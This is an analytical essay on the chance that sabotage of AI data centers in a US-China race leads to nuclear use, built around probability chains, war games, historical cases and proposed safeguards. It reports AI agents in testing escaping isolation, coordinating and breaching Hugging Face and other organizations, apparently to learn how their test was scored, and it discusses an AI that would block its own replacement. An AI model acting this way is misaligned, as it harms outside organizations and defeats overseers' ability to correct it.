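A high-altitude explosion would kill few people directly. Its gamma rays knock electrons loose from the air, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which produces an intense pulse of radio energy. This can damage electronic equipment. A slower disturbance follows and drives currents through long power lines, where it can overheat transformers. The fast pulse reaches everything in the explosion's line of sight. For an explosion at height h, and with R as the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometers, that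 covers all points on the ground within a distance of

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h)).

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion at a height of 30 kilometers would reach places up to about 620 kilometers away. At 400 kilometers, it would reach about 2,200 kilometers, enough to cover most of the continental United States from a point above Kansas. The pulse would not be equally strong everywhere in that area.

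Estimates of the damage differ. In 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, but the electronics of that time were much less delicate than today's. IAPS says a few such explosions could set American AI back by years. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, concluded in 2019 that one explosion could black out several states but would probably not destroy enough large transformers to cause a nationwide blackout lasting months. Its study was about the grid, so it doesn't show what would happen to AI chips inside metal cabinets and concrete buildings.

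A nuclear explosion in space would risk nuclear retaliation, though an attacker might hope that the victim would treat it as less than nuclear war because it would kill almost no one directly. American radars would detect the missile but couldn't show whether its warhead would explode in space or over a city. The blackout would also kill people by shutting down hospitals and water supplies. The United States builds its nuclear forces to survive the electromagnetic pulse from such an explosion, so it could still retaliate. China would have broken its most important nuclear promise, not to use nuclear weapons first, without disabling the American arsenal.

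This option makes sense only for leaders who have already concluded that they face something as bad as nuclear war. IAPS expects attacks at the top of the ladder to be much less likely than attacks at the bottom.

### How people behave in war games

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players to test the connection between cyberattacks and nuclear use. Teams played the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers created four versions of the crisis by varying whether a team had a cyberweapon that worked against the rival's nuclear command, and whether its own command was vulnerable to one.

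Teams with a cyberweapon posed the greater danger, because they grew overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Teams that learned of their own vulnerability did not rush to use nuclear weapons before losing them, but they were more inclined to let lower-ranking officers launch weapons or to automate the decision.

This suggests that, in a contest over AI, the confident side deserves at least as much attention as the frightened one. A state whose AI had found a way into its rival's nuclear command might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Its confidence could also be misplaced. The cyberattack might fail, or the rival might have secretly compromised the confident state's own systems, a possibility that Rendall and colleagues raise.

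People also seem to respond less violently to hacking than to bombing. In a survey experiment by Kreps and Schneider (2019), Americans were considerably more reluctant to escalate after a hypothetical cyberattack on the United States than after other kinds of attack that did similar damage. Schneider also cites studies of real cyber operations, which don't find that the operations make crises more violent.

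This evidence supports the expectation that sabotage would stay below the nuclear threshold, but the players risked nothing, the survey respondents were ordinary citizens, and the real operations mostly stole information or caused brief disruption. None of those operations destroyed a project that a great power thought would decide its future.

### Nuclear powers that came under attack

Ukraine has tested Russia's nuclear threats more thoroughly than any country has tested another's. In May 2024 it struck a Russian missile-warning radar station at Armavir, and that August it invaded Russia's Kursk region. In June 2025 it used smuggled drones to attack bases for nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

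Russia could have argued that the attacks on the radar and the bombers met its published conditions for nuclear use. Its 2024 doctrine lists attacks on military infrastructure that its nuclear forces need to respond, and the 2020 version had a similar clause. The 2024 doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. But Russia answered the bomber raid with large conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities. So a doctrine that permits nuclear use does not reliably predict it, at least when the losses are bearable.

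India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan on May 7 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan shot down some Indian aircraft, and the two sides exchanged drones and missiles. On May 10 India struck several air bases, including Nur Khan, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan indicated that the body in charge of its nuclear weapons would meet, then said no meeting was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

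Both cases show that missiles can hit a nuclear power's territory without starting a nuclear war, and that the attacked government can satisfy its public with a non-nuclear response. A strike on a few data centers that killed few people would seem less provocative than some of what Ukraine and India did.

Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers and India's attack on Pakistan are poor guides to a fight over national survival. Russia lost perhaps a tenth of its strategic bombers but kept all its land-based missiles and submarines, so it could wait without becoming defenseless. Ukraine also had no prospect of conquering it. If Russia had believed that losing those bombers would leave it permanently unable to defend itself against Ukraine, it might have acted differently. India said that it was attacking terrorists and did not want a wider war, and outside governments pressed both India and Pakistan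 to stop.

The closest case is Israel in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise. Israel probably had a small nuclear arsenal by then. At a meeting on the second day of the war, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan suggested preparing for a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, according to an account by Arnan Azaryahu, an adviser to a senior minister, that the historian Avner Cohen has published. Within days, Israeli forces were winning without nuclear weapons. A leader losing to a superintelligent opponent might not expect a similar recovery.

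The cases are also too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each attack had a one-in-four chance of leading to nuclear use, ten attacks in a row would still pass without it about 6 percent of the time.

### If the war begins over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would remove the main political obstacle to attacking data centers, which is that nobody wants to start a war over them. IAPS observes that attacks on AI sites on American soil would seem less outlandish once China and the United States were already fighting. If an AI system in Virginia or Guizhou were choosing targets in the Taiwan Strait, the other side would also have an ordinary military reason to destroy it.

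The war would also make each data center more valuable. A blockade alone could stop Taiwan's chip factories, which depend on imported materials and equipment, and replacing a destroyed data center would then take much longer. In the earlier example, destroying 60 percent of a project's computing power for 12 months delayed it by 7.2 months. If the loss of Taiwan's chips stretched replacement to 36 months, the same attack would delay the project by 21.6 months, provided the project would have lasted that long. An attack that made little sense in peacetime might therefore look worthwhile during the war.

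The United States could also destroy part of China's nuclear force without meaning to. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the United States would want to destroy its launchers to protect ships and the base on Guam. If it bombed Chinese computing centers in the same week, Beijing would have to decide whether the attacks were a conventional campaign or an attempt to eliminate its nuclear arsenal.

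War games about Taiwan are less reassuring than those about cyberattacks. In a 2022 game run by CNAS, the team playing China exploded a nuclear weapon off Hawaii as a demonstration, despite China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. *Confronting Armageddon*, published in 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports on 15 games about nuclear use in a war over Taiwan. Pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing and its leaders feared losing power. Some games ended in a general nuclear exchange. The most useful American measure was to offer China a way out that it could accept.

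American players could make such an offer over Taiwan, for instance by promising not to recognize its independence. A similar offer about superintelligence is harder to think of, because China would face the commitment problem again and have to trust Washington not to use its AI lead later.

The Pentagon's current review might slightly reduce this danger. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), which cites NBC News, Colby wants to give less weight to damage limitation, the aim of destroying much of an enemy's arsenal in a nuclear war. If China believed him, it would have less reason to fear a disarming strike. But the plans are secret, and the United States would still have the weapons to carry out such a strike.

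### When no government ordered the attack

Acton warned in 2020 that a state in a crisis might blame its opponent for a cyber operation by someone else. He was thinking of human attackers, but by 2026 AI agents had also broken into outside organizations without authorization. Biddle mentions disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their systems had entered other companies' networks during testing.

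In the largest known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to find out how the test they were taking would score them. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations in misconfigured tests dating back to April.

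Suppose the target had been a Chinese data center during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators would correctly trace the intrusion to computers belonging to an American company with military contracts, but they could easily be wrong about who had decided on it. If Washington replied that the software had acted on its own, Beijing might take this for a cover story, since a government that had ordered sabotage could use the same excuse.

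Washington might not know in time whether an American company's AI had carried out an attack. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. It took that long even though the company had access to its own records and no reason to fear a war. In a military crisis, a government might have to respond within hours, before the developer knew what its system had done.

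A single intrusion into a civilian network would be very unlikely to cause a nuclear launch. It would be more dangerous if it reached a system that also served nuclear forces, or came when Chinese leaders were already expecting an American attack on their AI program. Publicity about the 2026 incidents may reduce the risk a little, because a government that knows about them has reason to consider whether an intrusion was accidental before it retaliates.

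## How likely is the whole chain?

Oscar Delaney's IAPS essay on MAIM contains one of the few published sets of numbers for a conflict over AI dominance. He considers a China that wants to stop an American project and gives three probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

1. There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. He means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power.
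2. There is a 60 percent chance that China would then attack, and that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
3. There is a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25 percent. Delaney reads this as the chance that sabotage, or the fear of it, slows AI development by six months or more. This is the probability that coercion succeeds, and it leaves out the cases that carry most of the danger of war.

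| Outcome, if the United States is pulling ahead alone | Probability |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |

By Delaney's definition of the second condition, the six-month delay has already happened in both of the last two rows, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of that delay. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that China attacks and gets what it wants.

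### The dangerous branch

The last row is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 16.8 percent. Delaney doesn't estimate how often such a confrontation would turn nuclear. If 5 to 20 percent of them would, the chance of nuclear use by this route is about 0.8 to 3.4 percent.

The United States could refuse to back down without going to war. It could rebuild in hardened sites, spread its training across more locations and put up with further sabotage, or it could hack Chinese data centers in return. It might also be unsure whom to punish, as players were in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. Delaney also mentions a future in which the two countries keep racing, with neither a war nor a decisive winner.

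The assumed range of 5 to 20 percent comes from multiplying two probabilities. The low end combines a 25 percent chance that the confrontation becomes a conventional war with a 20 percent chance that such a war turns nuclear. The high end uses 50 and 40 percent. If Washington would almost always answer sabotage with sabotage, the figure should be well below 5 percent.

All of this also assumes that the United States is pulling ahead alone. Delaney's 70 percent is the chance that China would fear that situation, not the chance that it arises. If the chance of it arising by 2045 is 30 percent, the overall chance of nuclear use by this route falls to between 0.25 and 1 percent.

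That 30 percent is invented, and a better estimate is hard to make. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together about 80 people from government, industry and research to discuss AGI. Its *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that speakers cautioned against picturing a simple or symmetric race, because China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. This makes a sole American lead more likely, but it may also mean that Chinese leaders fear such a lead less. Participants also warned that such differences in approach, combined with limited transparency, could increase the risk of miscalculation.

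The estimate leaves out several other routes to nuclear use, which would raise the total. An attack that delayed the project by only two months wouldn't count under the second condition, but it could still start a war. Even if the United States eventually backed down, the conflict could turn nuclear before it did. The attacker could also be Russia, or an American government protecting its monopoly on AGI.

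A war that began over Taiwan needs a separate calculation, because only part of its nuclear risk would come from AI. If such a war had a 10 percent chance of turning nuclear without attacks on data centers and a 13 percent chance with them, the attacks would add 3 percentage points to the risk.

### Which numbers matter most

The next table starts from Delaney's figures and a 10 percent chance of nuclear use once the United States has refused to back down. Together these give 1.7 percent. Each row changes only one number. The ranges are illustrative.

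| Number changed | Range | Resulting chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 40% to 90% | 1.0% to 2.2% |
| China causes a six-month delay | 20% to 80% | 0.6% to 2.2% |
| The United States doesn't back down | 20% to 70% | 0.8% to 2.9% |
| The confrontation turns nuclear | 1% to 30% | 0.2% to 5.0% |
| All four at once | Lowest to highest | 0.02% to 15% |

The highest estimate is nearly a thousand times the lowest. The last step affects the estimate most because it has the widest plausible range. Knowing more about how a confrontation would unfold would narrow the estimate much more than knowing more about what Chinese leaders think about superintelligence.

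Much of the uncertainty about the last step comes from treating all attacks alike. Suppose three-quarters of the confrontations followed covert or cyber sabotage and had a 1 percent chance of turning nuclear, while one-quarter followed bombing and had a 15 percent chance. The average would be 4.5 percent, and the probability of the whole chain would be about 0.8 percent. Bombing would account for five-sixths of that risk. Its share could be even larger because Delaney's six-month threshold excludes most minor sabotage, so the attacks that meet it are probably more violent than average.

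Evidence that lowers one number can raise another. If Mazarr and his colleagues are right that neither country could destroy enough AI sites without nuclear weapons, China is less likely to achieve a long delay, which lowers the second number. But if China were determined to achieve one, it might consider a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would raise the last number.

### When the steps affect one another

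People tend to judge each step separately instead of assuming the earlier ones have happened. Delaney treats his three conditions as "largely independent", although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

This dependence lowers the danger. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that American leaders would back down, and China can partly tell whether they would. China attacks effectively in 80 percent of cases if they would back down and in 30 percent if they wouldn't. The overall chance of an effective attack is still 60 percent, as in Delaney's estimate, but most attacks now target a government that would back down. The probability of the dangerous branch falls from 16.8 percent to 8.4 percent.

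If American leaders knew that China would attack and that they themselves would give way, they might decide not to race, or at least not to race visibly, as Delaney also points out. There would then be no attack.

A shared belief can make several steps in the chain more likely at once. Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that superintelligence would be decisive gives the United States a reason to race and China a reason to attack. The same belief also makes an American compromise less likely. In the RAND exercises run by Predd and colleagues, players who saw an advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive American response.

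To see how much this could matter, suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one where both governments are convinced that superintelligence will decide everything and one where both doubt it.

| | Both convinced | Both doubtful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| China causes a six-month delay | 85% | 35% | 60% |
| The United States doesn't back down | 65% | 15% | 40% |
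| The confrontation turns nuclear | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Product of the four | 9.4% | 0.05% | 4.7% |

The averages of the first four rows are the same as before, and multiplying them gives 1.7 percent. But the true chance of nuclear use is the average of the two products, 4.7 percent, nearly three times as high. Almost all the danger is in the world where both governments are convinced, so an analyst who wants to know whether the risk is rising should watch for signs that Washington and Beijing are coming to share this belief.

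Both effects could occur together, and nobody has measured either. The first would help much only if China could read American intentions well, and leaders in the convinced world would be deciding under great pressure.

### Models and games

Game theorists ask what rational governments would do, given what they stand to gain and lose. Root begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

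In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other sabotages.

Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. One possible explanation is that a breakthrough could end the contest before the other player can punish the cheat.

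His last model adds dangers that both countries share. In the invented example, suppose that sabotage by either country creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. A country that sabotages alone now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But if it expects to be sabotaged, it still does better by sabotaging too, getting −1 instead of −2. Cooperation is then possible but depends on trust, which agrees with Katzke and Futerman's view of the race.

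Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND published a simpler model the year before, in which each country chooses whether to speed up AGI development. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they found that both countries speed up if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. If both think the opposite, cooperation becomes attractive, but it requires ways to share information and check compliance. In both their model and Root's, the outcome depends on what the two governments believe about shared risks.

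Neither result is a probability of war. In an equilibrium of mutual sabotage, sabotage is each side's best choice under the model's payoffs, but how well those payoffs describe real governments is a separate judgment. "Sabotage" also covers everything from corrupting a training run to firing a missile.

Games with human players avoid the assumption of perfect rationality. In April 2026 RAND introduced Breakwater, a game about the American and Chinese race to AGI. Its designers want to learn when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents the lessons of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, and a new game can't support much stronger conclusions.

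There is more experience with Intelligence Rising, a board game that usually has four teams representing AI companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports the developers' finding that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers also said this concern had been growing over time. Their finding supports the idea that falling behind is a motive for force, since players acted this way without being assigned payoffs.

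But the share of games that end in an attack can't simply replace a number in Delaney's chain. The designers choose scenarios in which transformative AI arrives and rivals compete for it, and the players know that the session will end in a few hours. They may be bolder than real leaders, or they may have had too little time to find a compromise.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

The estimate for the whole chain can be checked against estimates of nuclear war from all causes. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The median expert saw a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster saw a 1 percent chance.

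These totals should include the risk from the AI route. If there is a 30 percent chance that the United States will be pulling ahead alone by 2045, and a 1.7 percent chance of nuclear use in that situation, the chance of nuclear use by this route is about 0.5 percent. If one in five such uses grew into a war that killed more than 10 million people, the chance of such a war would be about 0.1 percent. That is a fiftieth of the experts' total and a tenth of the superforecasters', which is plausible.

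The highest combination in the earlier table fits the superforecasters' 1 percent less well, because it would give about 0.9 percent by 2045 and leave almost no room for wars over Taiwan, Ukraine or Kashmir. Anyone who believes those high numbers must therefore think the superforecasters greatly underestimated the overall risk of nuclear war. They may have, since few people were discussing attacks on data centers when they answered.

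Results from other surveys sound far more alarming. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), about 40 percent of more than 350 experts expected a world war within a decade, nearly half expected someone to use a nuclear weapon, and about two-thirds expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If half of a group thinks an event is slightly more likely than not and the rest think it nearly impossible, the group's average estimate is only about 25 percent. Still, the form of the questions can't entirely explain such a wide gap between the two surveys.

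### What history can and can't supply

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate the chance of an event that has not occurred in any trial so far, divides one by the number of trials plus two. Counting each year as a trial gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year, for nuclear use from any cause.

Laplace's rule of succession is nearly useless for estimating the chance of a preventive strike. Nuclear-armed states considered such strikes against the Soviet nuclear program in the late 1940s and against China's in the early 1960s and again in 1969, but held back each time. From these three cases, the rule gives a one-in-five chance of a strike on the next occasion. With so few cases, that figure mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption that every probability is equally likely.

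A different choice of cases gives a much higher number. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12, or 75 percent, that ended in war. But 14 of the 16 began before nuclear weapons existed, and the other two, the Cold War and the rise of Germany after 1990, passed without war. Critics also object to how he selected and described his cases, since historians remember rivalries that led to war better than those that faded.

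The past attacks on nuclear powers that did not lead to nuclear use are also a biased sample, because leaders usually attack a nuclear power only when they expect to avoid nuclear retaliation. When India struck Pakistan in 2025, for example, it stated the limits of its strikes and presumably expected Pakistan to respect them. A government that attacked because it expected to lose its independence might accept a risk of nuclear retaliation that these earlier attackers would have refused.

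Survival distorts the evidence about the worst outcome. If a nuclear war had killed nearly everyone, hardly anyone would be left to study the record, so almost anyone who studies it will find no such war. This doesn't apply to smaller uses. If a single nuclear bomb had been dropped on an army in 1975, plenty of people would have survived to record it, so the absence of such attacks is evidence that leaders are reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

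### What the probability is multiplied by

"Nuclear use" covers an enormous range of harm. A demonstration explosion over the open sea might kill no one. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. An exchange of hundreds of warheads would kill tens or hundreds of millions directly, and the smoke might cause a famine that kills many more.

In the proposed mechanism, burning cities produce soot. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it can block sunlight for years, cooling the surface and ruining harvests in countries far from the war. *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, 2022) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the consequences.

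| Warheads exploded on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war between the United States and Russia. A large war between the United States and China might come closest to the third row in the number of warheads, since China has about 620, but its effects would depend on the targets, because warheads aimed at desert missile silos would start much smaller fires than warheads aimed at cities. The famine figures also assume that countries stop trading food, but governments might reduce the famine by sharing supplies or feeding people grain now grown for animals.

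Scientists dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a 100-warhead war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot stayed too low to change the climate for long. Robock and others replied that the simulated area, based on a suburb of Atlanta, had far less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and that the simulation stopped too soon. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in 2020 that the result depended heavily on how much fuel the fires had. The US National Academies reviewed the subject in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) and found large uncertainties all along the chain, from what would burn to how societies would cope.

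Most expected deaths come from the rare large war. If four in five nuclear uses kill 100,000 people and one in five grows into the 500-warhead exchange, the 1.7 percent chance of nuclear use from the earlier example gives about 1,300 expected deaths from the smaller uses. The larger exchange adds about 550,000 from its direct effects alone, or about 9 million if everyone without food in Xia and colleagues' estimate died. Whether the soot rises therefore changes the expected toll by a factor of about 16, much less than the nearly thousandfold range in the probability of nuclear use.

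## Which measures lower the danger, and at what cost?

The chance of nuclear use over AI is a product of several probabilities, so a measure that halves one of them halves the total, provided it doesn't raise another. Suppose, starting from the figures that gave a 1.7 percent chance of nuclear use, that hardening data centers cuts China's chance of delaying an American project by six months from 60 to 30 percent. If the hardening mainly stops hackers, a larger share of the attacks that still succeed will be bombings, and the chance that a confrontation turns nuclear might rise from 10 to 25 percent. The total would then be 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 2.1 percent, which is higher than the original 1.7 percent. Protection good enough to cut China's chance to 10 percent would lower the total to 0.7 percent, even if the chance of a confrontation turning nuclear stayed at 25 percent.

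### Motive: making it safer to fall behind

A state that could accept its rival's lead would have little reason to attack. An American promise not to force regime change in China might make its lead easier to accept, but the promise would run into the commitment problem. Oscar Delaney of IAPS mentions building the promise into the AI itself as one possible answer. American developers would add a rule to their model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave, that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments. The AI would also have to block any attempt to build a successor without this rule.

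China would need proof that the model followed the document and that no other model lacked the rule. The blocking clause also has a drawback for Americans, because an AI that stops its owners from replacing it would be very hard to correct if it had other faults. Delaney expects the United States might be unwilling to bind itself so tightly.

Sharing the gains from AI might work better. In the earlier model of a power shift, in the case closest to an attack on data centers, the declining state got 1.5 from striking and 1 from waiting, before counting any losses from nuclear war. If the leader guaranteed it a share s of the prize in each of the ten later periods, waiting would be worth 1 + 10s. A 5 percent share would remove the motive to strike, as long as a state that attacked lost its share. If the declining state saw only an even chance that the leader would keep its word, it would need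 10 percent. If a strike would settle the contest permanently, it would need 45 percent, even if it fully trusted the leader.

O'Keefe and colleagues' *The Windfall Clause* (2020) similarly proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A government's promise would be harder to enforce than a company's. Benefits that the leader hands over early, such as chips or trained models, are more credible, but they also strengthen the rival. Washington has been moving away from such sharing. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

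A joint slowdown would postpone the shift in power for both countries. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably also limit its own AI in exchange for American limits, and that American leaders could avoid appearing to surrender by citing their own safety concerns. But a secret project can gain more as everyone else slows down, so the arrangement would need reliable checks. It also lacks support in the White House. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

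China could reduce its fear of attack without trusting anyone, by making its nuclear forces harder to find and its command networks harder to hack. The United States could help by formally accepting that it is vulnerable to Chinese nuclear retaliation and pledging not to try to change that, which no administration has done. One drawback is that allies such as Japan might then doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to defend them.

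### Detection: checking what a rival is doing

Satellites and spies can't reliably show how close a rival is to superintelligence, so states that wanted more certainty would have to let each other inspect their AI development. Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of all its training runs. Inspectors would read the snapshots on a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each one came from. They could rerun part of the training to check the answer. If 1 percent of the chips held snapshots from a forbidden project, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

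This works only for chips the inspectors know about. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories, confirm that owners have decommissioned old chips, and add location features to new ones. Their purpose is to keep chips away from terrorists, but the same records would help rivals count each other's computing power.

One way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometers from the server. The check shows roughly where the chip is but not what it is being used for, and a thief who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

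In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that uses such delays to estimate where its chips are. Chinese regulators had already summoned the company that July over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied existed. China may also come to rely less on chips that Americans could track. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

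An AI inspector could in principle protect secrets better than a human one. It would run inside the rival's data center, read the code and records, report only whether the developer had kept to the agreed limits, and then be erased. But both governments would have to trust it, and either could suspect the other of hiding instructions in it. When Anthropic had Claude rate the automation of the company's own research, Anthropic chose both the records and the model, so a rival government would have no reason to rely on the result.

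None of these techniques was ready in 2026 to enforce an agreement between the United States and China. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND identified six largely independent approaches to verification, but warned that researchers had yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary technologies. METR struggled to interpret even Anthropic's internal evidence, which suggests that an agreement should limit something simple, such as computing power.

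Delaney favors research on verification whatever one thinks of MAIM, because it would make a future agreement possible without committing anyone to one. Using the results would carry risks, since inspectors would learn where a data center's power and cooling are weakest, information an attacker could use. Without agreed limits, inspections could also confirm a rival's fears and prompt an attack.

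### Means: where to build and how strongly to protect

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI data centers far from population centers. Delaney would also keep them away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. An attack would then kill fewer people and put less pressure on the attacked country to retaliate.

But a leader might find it easier to approve a strike that would kill a dozen technicians in a desert than one that would kill hundreds of people in a suburb. If remote siting doubled the number of attacks, it would have to cut the chance of nuclear use after each one by more than half to lower the overall risk of nuclear use. Remote siting would probably help against an attacker already determined to strike, but it could tempt an undecided one.

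There is sharper disagreement over how secure AI developers should be. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for AI developers. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, while level 5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should not pursue level 5, because weaker security would let rival governments see into each other's projects and sabotage them by hacking, making them less likely to resort to missiles.

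But criminals could also exploit a flaw left open for Chinese intelligence, and advanced AI will probably give more people the skill to do so. Inspections are a better way to combine secrecy with reassurance, because the developer could protect its models as strongly as possible while invited inspectors confirmed how much computing power it was using. Until the two countries agree on inspections, however, every improvement in one side's security leaves the other knowing less.

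Hardening raises a similar problem. When the United States, Britain and France revealed Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, Barack Obama said its size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program". Iran said it had built the plant underground because it feared an attack. Both explanations can be true, and a rival that saw a superintelligence project move underground would have to plan for the worse one.

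Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry while also reassuring China through greater transparency. These aims conflict because inspectors can't count chips at a site that nobody has declared. Protections such as spare transformers, backup copies and extra capacity at known sites avoid the conflict, since they would help a developer recover from an attack without making its project look secret.

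### Escalation: limiting a fight that has begun

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders, so that each government knows which kinds of interference the other regards as minor and which as grave. But an attacker might then treat everything below the gravest level as permitted.

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents would also depend on companies telling their governments what their AI had done. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious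 an incident must be before one warns the other.

States can also agree in advance not to attack certain targets. India and Pakistan did this for nuclear facilities in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, including in 2026, eight months after their four-day war. The United States and China could exchange lists of AI data centers, but neither would want to list a secret project, and a list could also help an attacker. India and Pakistan also had a stronger incentive to agree, because bombing a reactor could spread radiation over both countries, while destroying a rival's data center might seem to have no downside for the attacker.

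Moving military computing out of commercial data centers would make it easier for an attacker to avoid nuclear systems, and for the victim to believe that the attacker had tried to. The armed forces would lose some of the savings and flexibility of commercial clouds. Schneider's analysis of nuclear networks suggests that separate military sites would also be more tempting targets.

| Link in the chain | Measure | Who suggests it | How it could backfire |
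|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Promises not to overthrow a rival | Delaney, for those who prefer an American race to MAIM | The leader can break them once it has won |
| Motive | Shared benefits | O'Keefe and colleagues, for company profits | Early transfers strengthen the rival |
| Motive | Joint slowdown | Delaney, as a possible settlement | A secret project gains more |
| Detection | Inspections | Shavit, Baker and colleagues | Inspectors learn secrets and weak points |
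| Detection | Chip tracking | Hendrycks and colleagues, against terrorists | Buyers turn to chips that nobody tracks |
| Detection | AI-assisted verification | Delaney supports verification research in general | One side may secretly control the inspector |
| Means | Remote siting | Hendrycks and colleagues | Leaders find a strike easier to approve |
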